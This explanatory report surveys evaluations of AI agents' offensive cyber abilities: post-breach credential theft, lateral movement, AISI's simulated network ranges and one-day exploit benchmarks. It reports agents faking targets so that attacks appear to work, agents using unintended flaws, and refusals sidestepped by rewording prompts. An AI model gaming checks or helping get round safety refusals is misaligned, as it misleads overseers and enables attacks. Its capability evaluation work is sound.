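The clearest separate rates for these tasks come from *AutoAttacker* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built an agent to carry out attacks after a break-in and tested it on 14 tasks, three of which involved Windows credentials. The agent attempted each task nine times, three at each of three settings for the randomness of the model's output. With GPT-4, it stole stored credentials in all nine attempts, extracted password hashes in seven, and used a stolen hash to gain access in all nine. With GPT-3.5, it completed none of the three credential tasks, and with two of Meta's Llama 2 models, it completed none of the 14.

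The paper claims a perfect success rate for GPT-4 at the least random setting, but its results show two successes in three attempts on one of the other tasks. The samples are also so small that the 95% Wilson interval for three successes in three attempts runs from 44% to 100%.

GPT-4 is much older than the models in the Canadian study, but its scores on these tasks look better than most of theirs because its test was far easier. The researchers supplied the foothold, switched off the antivirus software and gave the agent a detailed objective for each task. The instructions could even name the method, though in its failed attempts at extracting hashes GPT-4 tended to choose a different one. The agent didn't have to work out whose credential it needed, which machine might hold it or what to do with it afterwards. The 2024 rates therefore measure whether an agent can carry out a known technique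 under favourable conditions. The agents in the Canadian study had to carry out a series of dependent steps, and when they weren't given the expert's plan, they also had to work out what those steps were.

Larger tests in 2026 usually score the two stages together. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated networks with 156 internal machines. It reports one score for breaking in through web applications and another for everything after the foothold. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 31.7% of the tasks after the foothold, or 46.3% with more concrete hints. Those tasks combine exploration, privilege escalation, credential use and lateral movement, so the 31.7% could reflect weak credential harvesting, weak lateral movement or neither. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) also puts credential theft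 and lateral movement in one category, the compromise of enterprise networks.

Other stages do have their own success rates. The survey cites a specially trained model that had a 95.8% success rate at privilege escalation on Linux. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) covers persistence, which means keeping access to a system over time, for example after a restart. With a basic scaffold, the best agent succeeded on 42.4% of the benchmark's 203 tasks. The benchmark divides persistence into levels, and the main drop in success, 12 to 23 percentage points depending on the scaffold, came between writing the necessary file and getting the system to adopt it. An optimistic judge could easily miss this kind of failure, because the file is there and looks right.

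Credential harvesting appears to have no equivalent benchmark, and isolated success rates for it are scarce. *PentestEval* (2025), which scores six stages of a penetration test separately, says that existing benchmarks offer limited support for doing this. Testers could isolate credential harvesting by starting an agent on many differently configured machines, some with a usable credential and some without, and checking whether it finds the credential or correctly reports that there is none. To isolate lateral movement, they could give the agent a valid credential and ask it to reach another machine. Both tests would make it much easier to tell why an attack chain failed, although an agent could pass both and still lose track of which identities it can use in a longer attack.

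Success rates for lateral movement may depend on how the network is set up. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), agents that had gained a foothold moved between machines in a network with no internal divisions and with credentials already in place. In a second network, divided into separate zones, they didn't get past the edge. The two networks differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much the existing credentials helped.

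*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set an attacking agent against a defending one. In one scenario, the defender blocked credential access and lateral movement, but the attacker could still explore the network. In another, both sides used Claude Opus 4.6 and the defender had a 30-minute head start. The defender replaced many of the network's credentials but left the default ones on the security monitoring system. Without a defender in the same scenario, the attacker had used that system to take over the whole domain.

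## Attacks on whole simulated networks

AISI tests credential theft and lateral movement as parts of one long attack on a simulated network, so its results don't separate the two stages either. They do show whether an agent can keep choosing its next step over many hours, using what it has found so far.

AISI has published results for three cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial one, and neither has defenders. Zero Energy is a corporate network with much stronger security.

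### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 hosts in four subnets, or separate sections. The agent can reach the network at the start but has no credentials. According to The Decoder, the agent has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move laterally and finally reach a protected database. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

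AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack, an average of 37.5 minutes per step. The steps are unlikely to be equally long, so an agent that completes 16 of them has not necessarily done work that would take an expert ten hours.

The designers put flaws into the network and arranged them so that each one leads further in. This guarantees a solution, so when an agent fails, the testers know that it missed something. It also gives them a list of steps for measuring partial progress. Every model faces the same list, which makes the step scores much easier to compare than those in the Canadian study, where agents often wrote their own lists.

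A planted route also makes the test easier than a real attack, because a real company's network may not have a way through. The Last Ones also has no defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alert, so it can keep retrying conspicuous actions until it runs out of tokens. AISI limited its conclusion accordingly after testing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had gained access to the network.

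### Where models stopped, and which ones finished

The best models of late 2025 completed roughly a third of the attack, according to AISI's July 2026 comparison of closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then made no further progress. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

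AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks the security skill that a particular step requires, or because it cannot keep a long plan going. The stall alone does not show which is the cause. The difference matters for predicting what the next model will do, because a general improvement in handling long tasks might get a model past the second kind of stall without any new knowledge of security.

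It also determines whether extra attempts would help. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. One of those runs might get much further if the model fails partly by bad luck, but all 70 will probably stop at the same step if the model lacks a skill that step requires.

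The table gives the results for models whose average or completion count is public.

| Model | Date of result | Average steps, out of 32 | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first figure | April 2026 | – | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, second figure | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
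| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also had ten runs but did not complete it in any of them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.4 an average pass rate of 52.4% on AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, which test one skill at a time. A model can therefore pass about half of its attempts at hard, separate tasks and still never complete an attack that links many easier steps.

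The published figures for GPT-5.5 differ. Digital Watch and The Decoder both report that it finished 2 of 10 runs in AISI's first evaluation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives 3 of 10 and does not explain the change. The institute may have done a new set of runs, tested a different version of the model or corrected a score. The two figures are compatible with the same level of ability. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time would finish exactly 2 of 10 runs in 28% of such tests and exactly 3 in 25%.

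The discrepancy affects the rankings. GPT-5.5 ranks behind the first version of Mythos Preview if it finished 2 runs, and ties with it if it finished 3. On the expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, with 71.4% against 68.6%. These results don't justify calling either model the better attacker.

The two results for Mythos Preview, on the other hand, are known to come from different checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that its developer is still training or adjusting. AISI received the newer checkpoint between the tests, and it finished 6 runs out of 10. AISI remarks that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new release. A model's name is therefore not enough to identify the version tested, and a combined result of 9 out of 20 would describe neither checkpoint.

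TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in one of ten runs, after the evaluators had given it initial access to the network. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed it, but the two models' averages were close, at 17 steps for Kimi K3 and 16 for Opus 4.6. Kimi K3's other nine runs averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6's average. The completed run is important evidence that Kimi K3 can carry out the whole attack, but it is very weak evidence that Kimi K3 is better at it than Opus 4.6.

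The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the joint British and American test that produced this result, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models. By then the strongest American models were averaging 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Two models that both finish nearly every run would score about the same even if one could attack far harder networks.

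### Cooling Tower

In Cooling Tower, an attacker has to get through an ordinary office network before reaching the industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network, and Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 didn't complete the range either.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, becoming the first model to do so. Those three runs are better evidence about industrial systems than the earlier failures, because the agent had to get through the industrial part to finish. However, they come from one undefended simulation, and a real plant may use different equipment and have operators who would notice something wrong.

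The newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, up from 3 for the earlier version. That increase alone could easily be chance, but it is more convincing because the newer checkpoint also completed a second network that the earlier version never did. AISI says it leaves the ranges out of its estimates of how quickly cyber capabilities are growing because two networks are still very few.

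AISI had written in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy for measuring differences between the most capable models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Zero Energy is the hardest so far.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The simulated network represents a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. The target is in the research forest, which is separate from the corporate and management forests.

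Help Net Security lists several of the network's other protections. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, so they don't leave credentials on ordinary machines as the technician at the imaginary engineering firm did. The network also signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes messages between machines harder to read or alter. Its machines run software that automatically blocks suspicious programs.

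The designers did not deliberately build a route to the goal into this network. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture, and the review found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which cites another outlet's summary. The agent started on an attack machine with access to the network but no credentials for its domains. AISI told it only its objective, which was to obtain the Administrator's password hash in the research domain.

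A failure is harder to interpret when the testers have not planted a route. An agent that fails on The Last Ones has missed a route that exists. If every agent had failed on Zero Energy, which has no planted route, the testers could not have known whether the agents were too weak or the network had no way in. The first success showed that the network, at least as AISI had built it, did have a way in, and that an agent that failed under the same conditions had missed it.

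It also removes the list of steps, because designers who don't know the route cannot say in advance what counts as a third of the way. They could still record which machines or forests an agent had taken over, but an agent could reach the target through a few machines, or take over many and get no closer. Completion is therefore the natural measure for such a network, even though it doesn't record near misses.

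GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, recovered the hash in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, the September version, did so in all 11 runs it completed. Mathur explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run. Excluding that run is reasonable because the agent didn't cause the problem, and counting it as a failure would only lower the rate to 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed in every attempt.

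The older model never succeeded, while the newer one, released about two months later, succeeded every time. A modest gain in reliability can have a large effect over a long chain of steps, so the newer model isn't necessarily a completely different kind of attacker. Without partial scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, we can't tell from the completion rates how large the improvement was.

AISI's description of the agents' behaviour suggests that how they dealt with obstacles explains at least part of the result. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. The agents in the Canadian study, by contrast, often kept rewording an approach whose underlying assumption was wrong. The networks differed greatly, so the comparison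 is only suggestive, but an agent that checks its assumptions should do better on a network with no planted route.

Infosecurity Magazine concludes that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but the magazine compares Mythos Preview's result on one network, The Last Ones, with the Astra models' results on another, Zero Energy. A comparison of the three OpenAI models is better controlled because they all attempted the same network.

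### Time and cost

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so their success rates cannot separate them. Time and cost can:

| Model | Finished runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The newer model was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Speed and cost can still show progress after a test's success rate has reached the maximum, although speed depends partly on the hardware as well as on how directly the model finds a solution.

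Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* takes its headline figure from the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, each roughly a third of the median. The fastest run may matter for judging how quickly a defender would have to react, but the median is the better guide to the usual cost of an attack.

The dollar figures are based on OpenAI's public prices, but the tested models had their cyber safeguards disabled. The versions sold to the public have those safeguards on, so an ordinary customer can't buy this performance for $168. That figure also excludes the cost of first getting into a real company's network.

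These costs are also hard to compare directly with those of The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI allowed on the easier network, but it cost about twice as much as a full-length run with Opus 4.6 because the price per token was more than two and a half times as high.

### Conditions that made Zero Energy easier

The most serious problem was a misconfigured router. AISI had intended the agents to break into the network's external hosts before they could reach its protected internal services. The error let them reach those services, including the domain controllers, directly from their starting machine. The agents still had no credentials, but Mathur quotes AISI as saying they began from a position of "assumed compromise", the usual term for a test in which the attacker is already inside.

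The results therefore don't show whether the Astra models could have got in from outside. They also complicate the statement that the network had no known attack path. Nobody planted a path, but somebody accidentally opened part of one, so the network that the agents attacked differed at an important point from the design that the reviewers examined. AISI's own checks missed the difference.

The results are still meaningful despite this error. Being able to reach a hardened service does not give an agent control of it, and the agents still had to get from no credentials to control of the research domain. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same extra access, and if so, its failures show that the error alone did not make the task easy.

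AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, which ran virtual machines inside other virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which isolates stored credentials from the rest of the system. A company that uses Credential Guard might have been harder to attack at any step that relied on taking credentials from a Windows machine. Readers cannot tell from the success rate how many runs depended on such a step.

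The "hardened" systems were also not fully up to date. They lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so any vulnerability those patches would have fixed was still open. Many real companies are at least that far behind. The agents had no internet access during the test, so they could not look up newly published flaws, which made their task harder than a real attacker's.

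The protective software on the machines worked automatically, and no person or AI system responded to its alerts. During a median run, GPT-6.2 Astra was active in the network for more than 15 hours without anyone investigating, disconnecting a machine or changing a password. The test measured whether the agents could overcome fixed defences, not whether they could avoid detection or finish before a security team stopped them.

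AISI calls its results a minimum, and says that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them. A different scaffold might, for example, have let GPT-5.6 Sol succeed or made GPT-6 Astra faster. But the minimum applies only to this network, where many conditions favoured the attacker. The models could succeed less often against a real company with the defences this network lacked.

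### What "every run" means

GPT-6.2 Astra found a way to the target on Zero Energy in all twelve runs, starting from the same point each time and without being told where to look. With so few runs, its true success rate could be somewhat below 100%, but it is very unlikely to be low.

The runs were probably also separate from one another. Together they took at least about 124 hours, assuming half were as quick as the fastest run and the rest took the median time. Testing lasted four days, or 96 hours, so some runs must have overlapped. AISI presumably gave the agents separate copies of the network, in which case no run could build on another's progress.

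The success rate doesn't measure how many ways into the network the agents found. The Astra models had 23 successful runs between them. If all 23 relied on the same weakness, one repair might block them all, but it would make little difference if the agents found several independent routes. The success rate is 100% either way, so a defender would learn more from a list of the routes.

Repeated runs on Zero Energy also cannot show how many other networks resemble it in the ways that mattered to the agents. If 40 of 100 companies had a weakness that an agent always finds and the other 60 had none it could use, tests on a copy of one of the 40 networks would give a success rate of 100%, but the rate across all 100 companies would be 40%.

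Zero Energy's designers tried to make it hard, though, which is the best argument for drawing a wider conclusion. If agents can defeat a network with three separate forests and carefully protected administrator accounts, they can probably also defeat many similar networks with fewer protections. The result also removes one reason for discounting AISI's earlier tests, that the models had only ever followed routes someone had laid out for them.

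The argument depends on designers being able to judge what is hard for an AI agent, and they misjudged this range. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian. Experts who overestimate how well one network will resist an agent may also be wrong about which other networks are easier, because they could trust a protection that makes no difference to an agent or dismiss as minor one that would stop it completely.

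Real networks also differ from Zero Energy in ways that could make an attack easier in some respects and harder in others. The simulated network is small, runs entirely on the company's own machines and has no real users. AISI notes that most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage identities, so an agent would face systems that this test did not include. Most real networks contain old machines and forgotten accounts, which would give an agent more false trails to follow but also more abandoned credentials to find.

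In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test agents from two starting positions, one outside and one inside. The results should show how much the Astra models' perfect scores depended on the router error. The error was essential if the models succeed only from inside, and it mattered much less if they succeed from both positions.

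## One-day exploit generation

On Zero Energy, the agents could use any weakness they found. In a test of one-day exploit generation, the testers instead pick a published vulnerability, and the agent has to turn what is known about it into a working attack. Failures are easier to interpret because the flaw is known to exist. Testers can also try hundreds of flaws instead of a few networks. Published success rates range from 5% to 100%, largely because the tests have different starting points and require different results.

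### What the agent receives

Testers may give an agent only a CVE number, or add the public description, which has a few sentences about the affected software and the type of flaw. Source code lets the agent study how the program works, and the patch shows which lines the maintainers changed, which usually points to the mistake. A running target lets the agent test its ideas. Some testers also supply an input that already triggers the flaw.

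In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at the network company Cisco, tested 17 models at six levels of this information. The lowest level contained only the CVE's description. The highest added its number, official metadata, a security advisory and related material from GitHub, a site where developers share code. The models drafted exploits without running them, and another language model marked the drafts against eight criteria. The researchers also trained a small model, which raised its marks for exploit quality by more than 42.5%, but it is not known how many more of its exploits would work.

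Refusals can also lower a score. In early trials, GPT-5 refused more than 82% of the team's requests for exploits, and newer models refused fewer than 10% after small changes to the wording. A low score from a model with its safeguards on may therefore reflect refusals more than a lack of ability.

### Five levels of success

Testers use the word "exploit" for results of very different strength. From weakest to strongest, an agent can achieve:

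1. A working vulnerable environment. The flawed version of the software runs, set up so that the flaw matters, but the agent has not attacked it yet.
2. A triggered fault. The agent makes the program misbehave, for example by crashing it, though the cause might be some other bug.
3. A proof of concept. The agent has an input that triggers the chosen flaw. Testers can confirm this by running the same input on the patched version, where the misbehaviour should disappear.
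4. A limited exploit. The attacker gains something, such as a private file, another user's session or control of part of the program's memory.
5. Arbitrary code execution. The attacker decides what the target runs.

Some flaws can only leak data or stop a service. If a flaw can only leak data, an agent that gets the data out has done everything the flaw allows. In one test of browser flaws, arbitrary code execution meant control of only the process that runs a page's code. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, compare this to taking over a browser tab. An attacker would need further flaws to take over the computer.

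### The 2024 experiment behind the 87% figure

Fang and colleagues gave their agent a CVE description and a running target. The agent was only 91 lines of code and had no separate planning component or helper agents. It could browse and search the web, use a command line, edit files and run programs. Its instructions encouraged it to be creative and not give up.

Fourteen of the 15 vulnerabilities came from the CVE catalogue. The last came from an academic paper about attacks on databases, and the researchers included it because it was complex and severe. A form of that attack had cost a cryptocurrency exchange $50 million. The researchers had to reproduce every flaw, so they excluded flaws in closed-source software and some in open-source software, for instance because the description was too vague or the software depended on unspecified components.

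The remaining flaws affected websites, software for running containers, and Python packages. Eight were rated high or critical in severity. A flaw that researchers can easily rebuild from a clear description may also be easier than average for an agent to exploit.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities within five runs each, which gives the 87% success rate. Its success rate over single runs was 40%. The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, exploited none. Two open-source vulnerability scanners also exploited none, but this comparison means little because the scanners are not built to carry out exploits on their own, and the researchers could not run them on several of the vulnerabilities.

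Both of GPT-4's failures may have had causes other than the exploit itself. In one, the agent could not operate a web application's menus. In the other, the detailed description of the vulnerability was in Chinese while the agent's instructions were in English, which the researchers think may have confused it.

The 87% success rate, or 13 of 15 vulnerabilities, combines limited exploits with the strongest kind. Four of the 15 vulnerabilities are plain cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker plant a script in a page that other people visit. Six others can lead to arbitrary code execution. Without the vulnerability descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only 7%.

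### Rebuilding known vulnerabilities in bulk

Fang and colleagues set up every target by hand. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the setup too. Their system, CVE-GENIE, starts from a CVE entry. One group of agents collects the source code, patch and security advisories, a second rebuilds the vulnerable software, a third writes an exploit, and a fourth writes a program that checks whether the exploit works. Critic agents review the work and can send it back for correction.

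CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each. The reproduced CVEs came from 267 projects in 22 programming languages, a much broader test than the one in 2024. But the aim was to build datasets of working vulnerabilities for other researchers, and the system used a proof of concept if the advisory contained one. A success can therefore mean that the agents got a published attack to work on a rebuilt program, which takes less skill than devising one. The system also writes its own checks, so one misunderstanding of the flaw could make both the exploit and its test wrong.

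*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) describes an earlier system, PoCGen, that succeeded on 77% of a curated set of flaws in npm packages, which are JavaScript libraries shared through a public registry. PoCGen combines a language model with software that traces how outside input reaches sensitive parts of a program. A library is usually much easier to set up than a complete web service, which may explain part of the gap between PoCGen's 77% and CVE-GENIE's 51%.

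Shaikh's own system, FORGE, writes a small web application around the vulnerable package and attacks that application, rather than rebuilding the original software. In a test on 603 CVEs from the CVE-GENIE set, 409 attacks (67.8%) at least triggered the flaw, at $1.50 per CVE. A language model graded the attacks on four levels, from no evidence to full compromise. For some types of flaw, such as cross-site scripting, fixed rules prevented it from giving the top grade.

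FORGE's 67.8% success rate doesn't mean it writes exploits better than CVE-GENIE. Shaikh excluded memory flaws in C and C++ programs, and triggering a fault is enough to count as success. FORGE also makes attacks easier by designing the generated applications to show error messages, hold data worth stealing and allow code execution. The agent receives coaching when it stops making progress. The vulnerable package is real, but an attacker might not be able to reach the same flaw in the product that originally used it.

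*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first tried 20 agents on three web vulnerabilities, then tested the best three agents on 80. In three of the four tasks, the agent had to complete a single stage of reproducing the vulnerability, such as setting up the environment or locating the flaw, and received the correct results of any earlier stages. In the fourth, it had to complete every stage itself. This design shows which skill an agent lacks, something tests of lateral movement rarely show.

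The agents did reasonably well on simple flaws in libraries but consistently failed on complex services with several components. They often got exploit code to run but failed to trigger the flaw. When Liu and colleagues gave them incomplete login information, performance fell by more than 33.3%.

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets the hardest starting point, giving the agent only the CVE number of a flaw in the firmware of an internet-connected device. The agent has to find the right firmware online, unpack it, identify the vulnerable program, get it running without the device, and then trigger the flaw. Five models each attempted 30 flaws three times, for a total of 450 runs.

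Only 8 of the 150 combinations of flaw and model (5.3%) succeeded in any of the three runs. Counting each run separately, 16 of 450 (3.6%) succeeded. The successes covered five of the 30 flaws. GLM-5.2 triggered all five, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash triggered one each and MiMo V2.5 triggered none. A lead of four flaws would be weak evidence by itself that GLM-5.2 performs better, but it also got further on average, partly because it was better at finding the firmware.

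### Why building the environment is often the obstacle

In ReproBench, the real firmware service ran properly, or nearly so, in 11 of the 150 combinations, and the agent triggered the flaw in 8 of those 11. FORGE shows the same pattern on a larger scale. 179 of its 194 failures happened before the attacking agent had a working application. Once the application worked, the agent triggered the flaw 96.5% of the time.

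The evidence is less clear for CVE-GENIE. Shaikh classifies 110 of its 413 failures as setup failures and 198 as running out of time or money. Some of the 198 may have run out during setup, but the total doesn't show how many.

One reason is that people write CVE entries to tell administrators what to update, not to help anyone rebuild the flawed version. Ullah and colleagues found that many projects had incomplete or wrong installation instructions, and that agents overlooked these mistakes unless a separate agent studied the project first. Old software may depend on packages that have since changed or disappeared. A web service may need a database, user accounts and an unusual configuration before anyone can reach the flaw. Firmware often needs hardware that the agent doesn't have. In six of ReproBench's 16 successful runs, the agent avoided much of this trouble because the device and the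 test machine used the same type of processor.

Reproducing vulnerabilities is slow for people too. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 participants spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory vulnerabilities in Linux, an average of nearly ten hours per vulnerability.

When the real target would not run, agents often built an imitation of the device or the vulnerable program and demonstrated the attack on that. This happened in 45.3% of ReproBench's runs. He et al. gave these runs no credit for getting the service running or triggering the flaw. A less careful check could have accepted many of them, because the agent had a script, a target and an attack that appeared to work. To catch similar substitutions, FORGE checks that each generated application really uses the vulnerable package and doesn't contain fake services.

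Whether these failures matter depends on who would use the agent. An attacker who wants to break into a server already online doesn't have to build it, although a private copy is useful for practice. ReproBench's 5.3% therefore probably understates how often the same models could exploit a flaw on a running target. A security team checking whether a new CVE affects it may have to start with little more than the CVE entry. For that team, a high score on targets that somebody else prepared would overstate how often the agent would succeed.

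### From a triggered fault to code execution

Most of these bulk tests stop at or near a proof of concept. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how much further an agent can get. Its 41 vulnerabilities are all in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and many other browsers. The agent receives a short description, the patch, the source code and working copies of the program with the usual defences switched on. It doesn't receive a proof of concept, although many of the patches include a test that partly serves as one.

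The task is also hard for people. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working code-execution exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 in use at the time.

ExploitBench divides exploit development into 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers. The agent first has to reach the faulty code and then trigger the flaw. Next it has to build primitives, which are reusable abilities such as reading a memory location of its choice. At first these work only inside the sandbox, a protected region meant to contain the damage from a flaw in V8. The agent then needs primitives that work outside the sandbox, and finally control over what the program executes. Programs check every capability without a judge model.

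The table gives the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which six of the nine models reached each point in at least one of three runs:

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive outside the sandbox | Arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
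| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview scores 90% and GPT-5.5 scores 66% if success means triggering the flaw, but the same runs score 44% and 0% if it means arbitrary code execution. The level chosen can therefore determine whether GPT-5.5 appears moderately less capable than Mythos Preview or not capable at all. Counting only the top level can also hide partial progress, since Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 both score zero there even though Opus got much further.

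Mythos Preview's 18 successes were fairly repeatable, with two of the three runs ending in code execution for the typical vulnerability among them. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, count 21 successes because they include a second set of runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. Both counts are correct, but the higher one is based on six attempts at each vulnerability instead of three.

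*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers much more software, with 898 vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, V8, and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw, which is close to a proof of concept, and has to turn this into code execution. It must then submit a hidden string that it could not normally read. A judge agent reviews the record of the run and rejects attacks that used a different flaw or copied a known public exploit.

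With a two-hour limit and the optional defences turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 vulnerabilities (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview obtained the hidden string on 226, but did not use the intended flaw in 69 of those cases. A defender would count all 226 as break-ins, but 157 is the better measure of one-day exploit writing, because an agent that finds an easier way in has not shown that it can exploit the flaw it was given.

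Mythos Preview scored 44% on ExploitBench with defences on, but only 17% on ExploitGym, even though it was given a triggering input and defences were off. The different targets explain little of this gap, since it succeeded on only 38 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 vulnerabilities, or 21%. The number of attempts is a more likely reason, because ExploitBench counts the best of three runs and ExploitGym, according to Lee and Brumley, uses one. ExploitGym also normally withholds the patch, limits time instead of the number of actions, and uses its own selection of vulnerabilities. Any of these differences could affect the score as much as the defences do.

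### GPT-6 Astra and two sets of V8 vulnerabilities

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports ExploitBench scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI tested its own models without their usual safeguards.

These percentages may not be shares of vulnerabilities exploited. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says its chart of the public ExploitBench leaderboard shows the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates. A model can get a respectable score on that measure without ever achieving code execution. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% must be an average over runs or capabilities, because 78.5% of 41 vulnerabilities is 32.2, which isn't a whole number. It therefore isn't comparable to Mythos Preview's 18 of 41.

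GPT-6 Astra's perfect score means it must have achieved code execution on every vulnerability at least once, whether the score measures capabilities or code execution. But which of these it measures determines whether the score shows success in every run or only in the best ones.

In a separate internal test, OpenAI used 20 browser vulnerabilities, all V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. It chose recent ones to limit contamination. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, which OpenAI describes as rates of arbitrary code execution. Since 39.0% of 20 is 7.8, the figure is presumably an average over repeated runs.

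The two sets are easy to confuse because both consist of V8 flaws and OpenAI calls both ExploitBench. The 100% score is for the public set of 41 older flaws, and the 39.0% score is for the internal set of 20 recent ones. The 100% score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra exploited all 20 recent flaws.

The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop from 100% to 39.0% is not necessarily an effect of memorisation. Cheng and colleagues write that the public set came from a tracker of V8 exploits, which suggests that many of those flaws were already known to be exploitable. OpenAI chose the newer flaws by date and severity, and some of them may not allow code execution. The two percentages may also measure different things.

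GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell more steeply, from 78.5% to 5.5%. It might have relied more on what it had already seen, or a weaker model might fail more often on a harder set. GPT-6 Astra was better at writing exploits on both tests. Its 39.0% score is the better guide to how it would do on a newly disclosed V8 flaw, although that estimate is based on 20 flaws and a test that OpenAI designed and ran.

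### The tests side by side

A model's score can vary widely with what a test counts as success. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4% on *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), which grades proofs of concept for 344 flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, which requires code execution. The gap is consistent with code execution being harder, but the two tests use different flaws, so it doesn't show exactly how much harder.

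| Test | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent of 2024 | Description, running target | Limited exploit or code execution, depending on the flaw | 13 of 15 flaws within five runs |
| PoCGen | Vulnerable npm package | Proof of concept | 77% |
| CVE-GENIE | CVE entry and linked material | Working environment and proof of concept | 428 of 841 flaws |
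| Agents on 80 web flaws | Varies by stage | Each stage up to a proof of concept | Reasonable on simple libraries, poor on complex services |
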